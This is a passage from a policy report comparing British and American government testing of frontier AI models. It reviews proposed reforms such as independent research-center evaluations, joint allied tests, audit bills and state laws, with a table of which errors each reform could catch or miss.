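### Britain's arrangement

AISI publishes much more about its methods than CAISI does, including its own mistakes, so outsiders can catch some of its errors. But it still depends on developers' goodwill for access to models, so the bigger danger in Britain is that AISI tests a dangerous model late or never. In the United States, the bigger danger is that the NSA tests the model but misjudges its risk, and no outsider finds out.

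The parliamentary committee's proposed regulator would address the British problem if it could demand access as well as delay a release. Keeping it separate from AISI would also let AISI report a result without having to decide what happens to the product. The regulator is only a recommendation so far.

### Proposed reforms

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges which models meet it. The memo warns that a dangerous model could go undesignated. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. These centers already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for money. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

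The centers would report that a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it or is "undetermined". The last option would especially help prevent false negatives, because evaluators who ran out of time or tokens wouldn't have to report a pass.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for roughly 15 to 30 evaluations a year. After the first year, each evaluation would therefore cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million. At those prices, CAISI's entire budget would pay for three to 15 evaluations.

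The plan has two weaknesses. The proposed centers would be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centers and employs the official who makes the decision. They would also use the same classified benchmark. Suppose a threshold that is too high lets through 20% of dangerous models, and mistakes in running the tests let through another 10%. A second team could catch most of the 10% but none of the 20%, so someone would also have to review the benchmark itself.

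The former State Department official wants regular joint assessments with allies. A second government with its own tasks and scaffold could catch mistakes the first missed, and it would have less reason to favor American companies. This works less well if both governments use the same tests.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that supports the bill, wants a competitive market of independent verifiers (Capitol Releases). The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government testing could be faster and more independent with only about five frontier developers. Competition could also reward lenient auditors if developers choose and pay them.

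Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

| Reform | Mistake it could catch | Mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research centers run the NSA's tests | Errors in running or scoring a test | A threshold that is too high |
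| CAISI publishes its assessments | Weak elicitation and misleading comparisons | Errors in classified tests |
| A larger CAISI budget | Rushed tests and models nobody had time to test | Findings that officials suppress |
| Joint tests with allies | One team's faulty setup, or political spin | Blind spots that both teams share |
| Adding open-weight models to the framework | A dangerous American open model that was exempt | Models from developers who don't take part |
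| Independent audits | False or incomplete claims by developers | Problems that a lenient auditor overlooks |
| Approval before release | Dangerous models that skip testing | A dangerous model that passes |
| Evaluators inside companies | Poor access, or changes made after a test | Changes that others make to open-weight models |

None of the bills had become law by December 4. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what they will do about AI. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) predicts that it will be hard for them to act, partly because Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The accord he signed with AI companies in September relies on voluntary measures, including outside audits.

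States are moving faster. According to Tam in *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. But an audit of whether a company follows its own rules won't necessarily test how well its models can hack.
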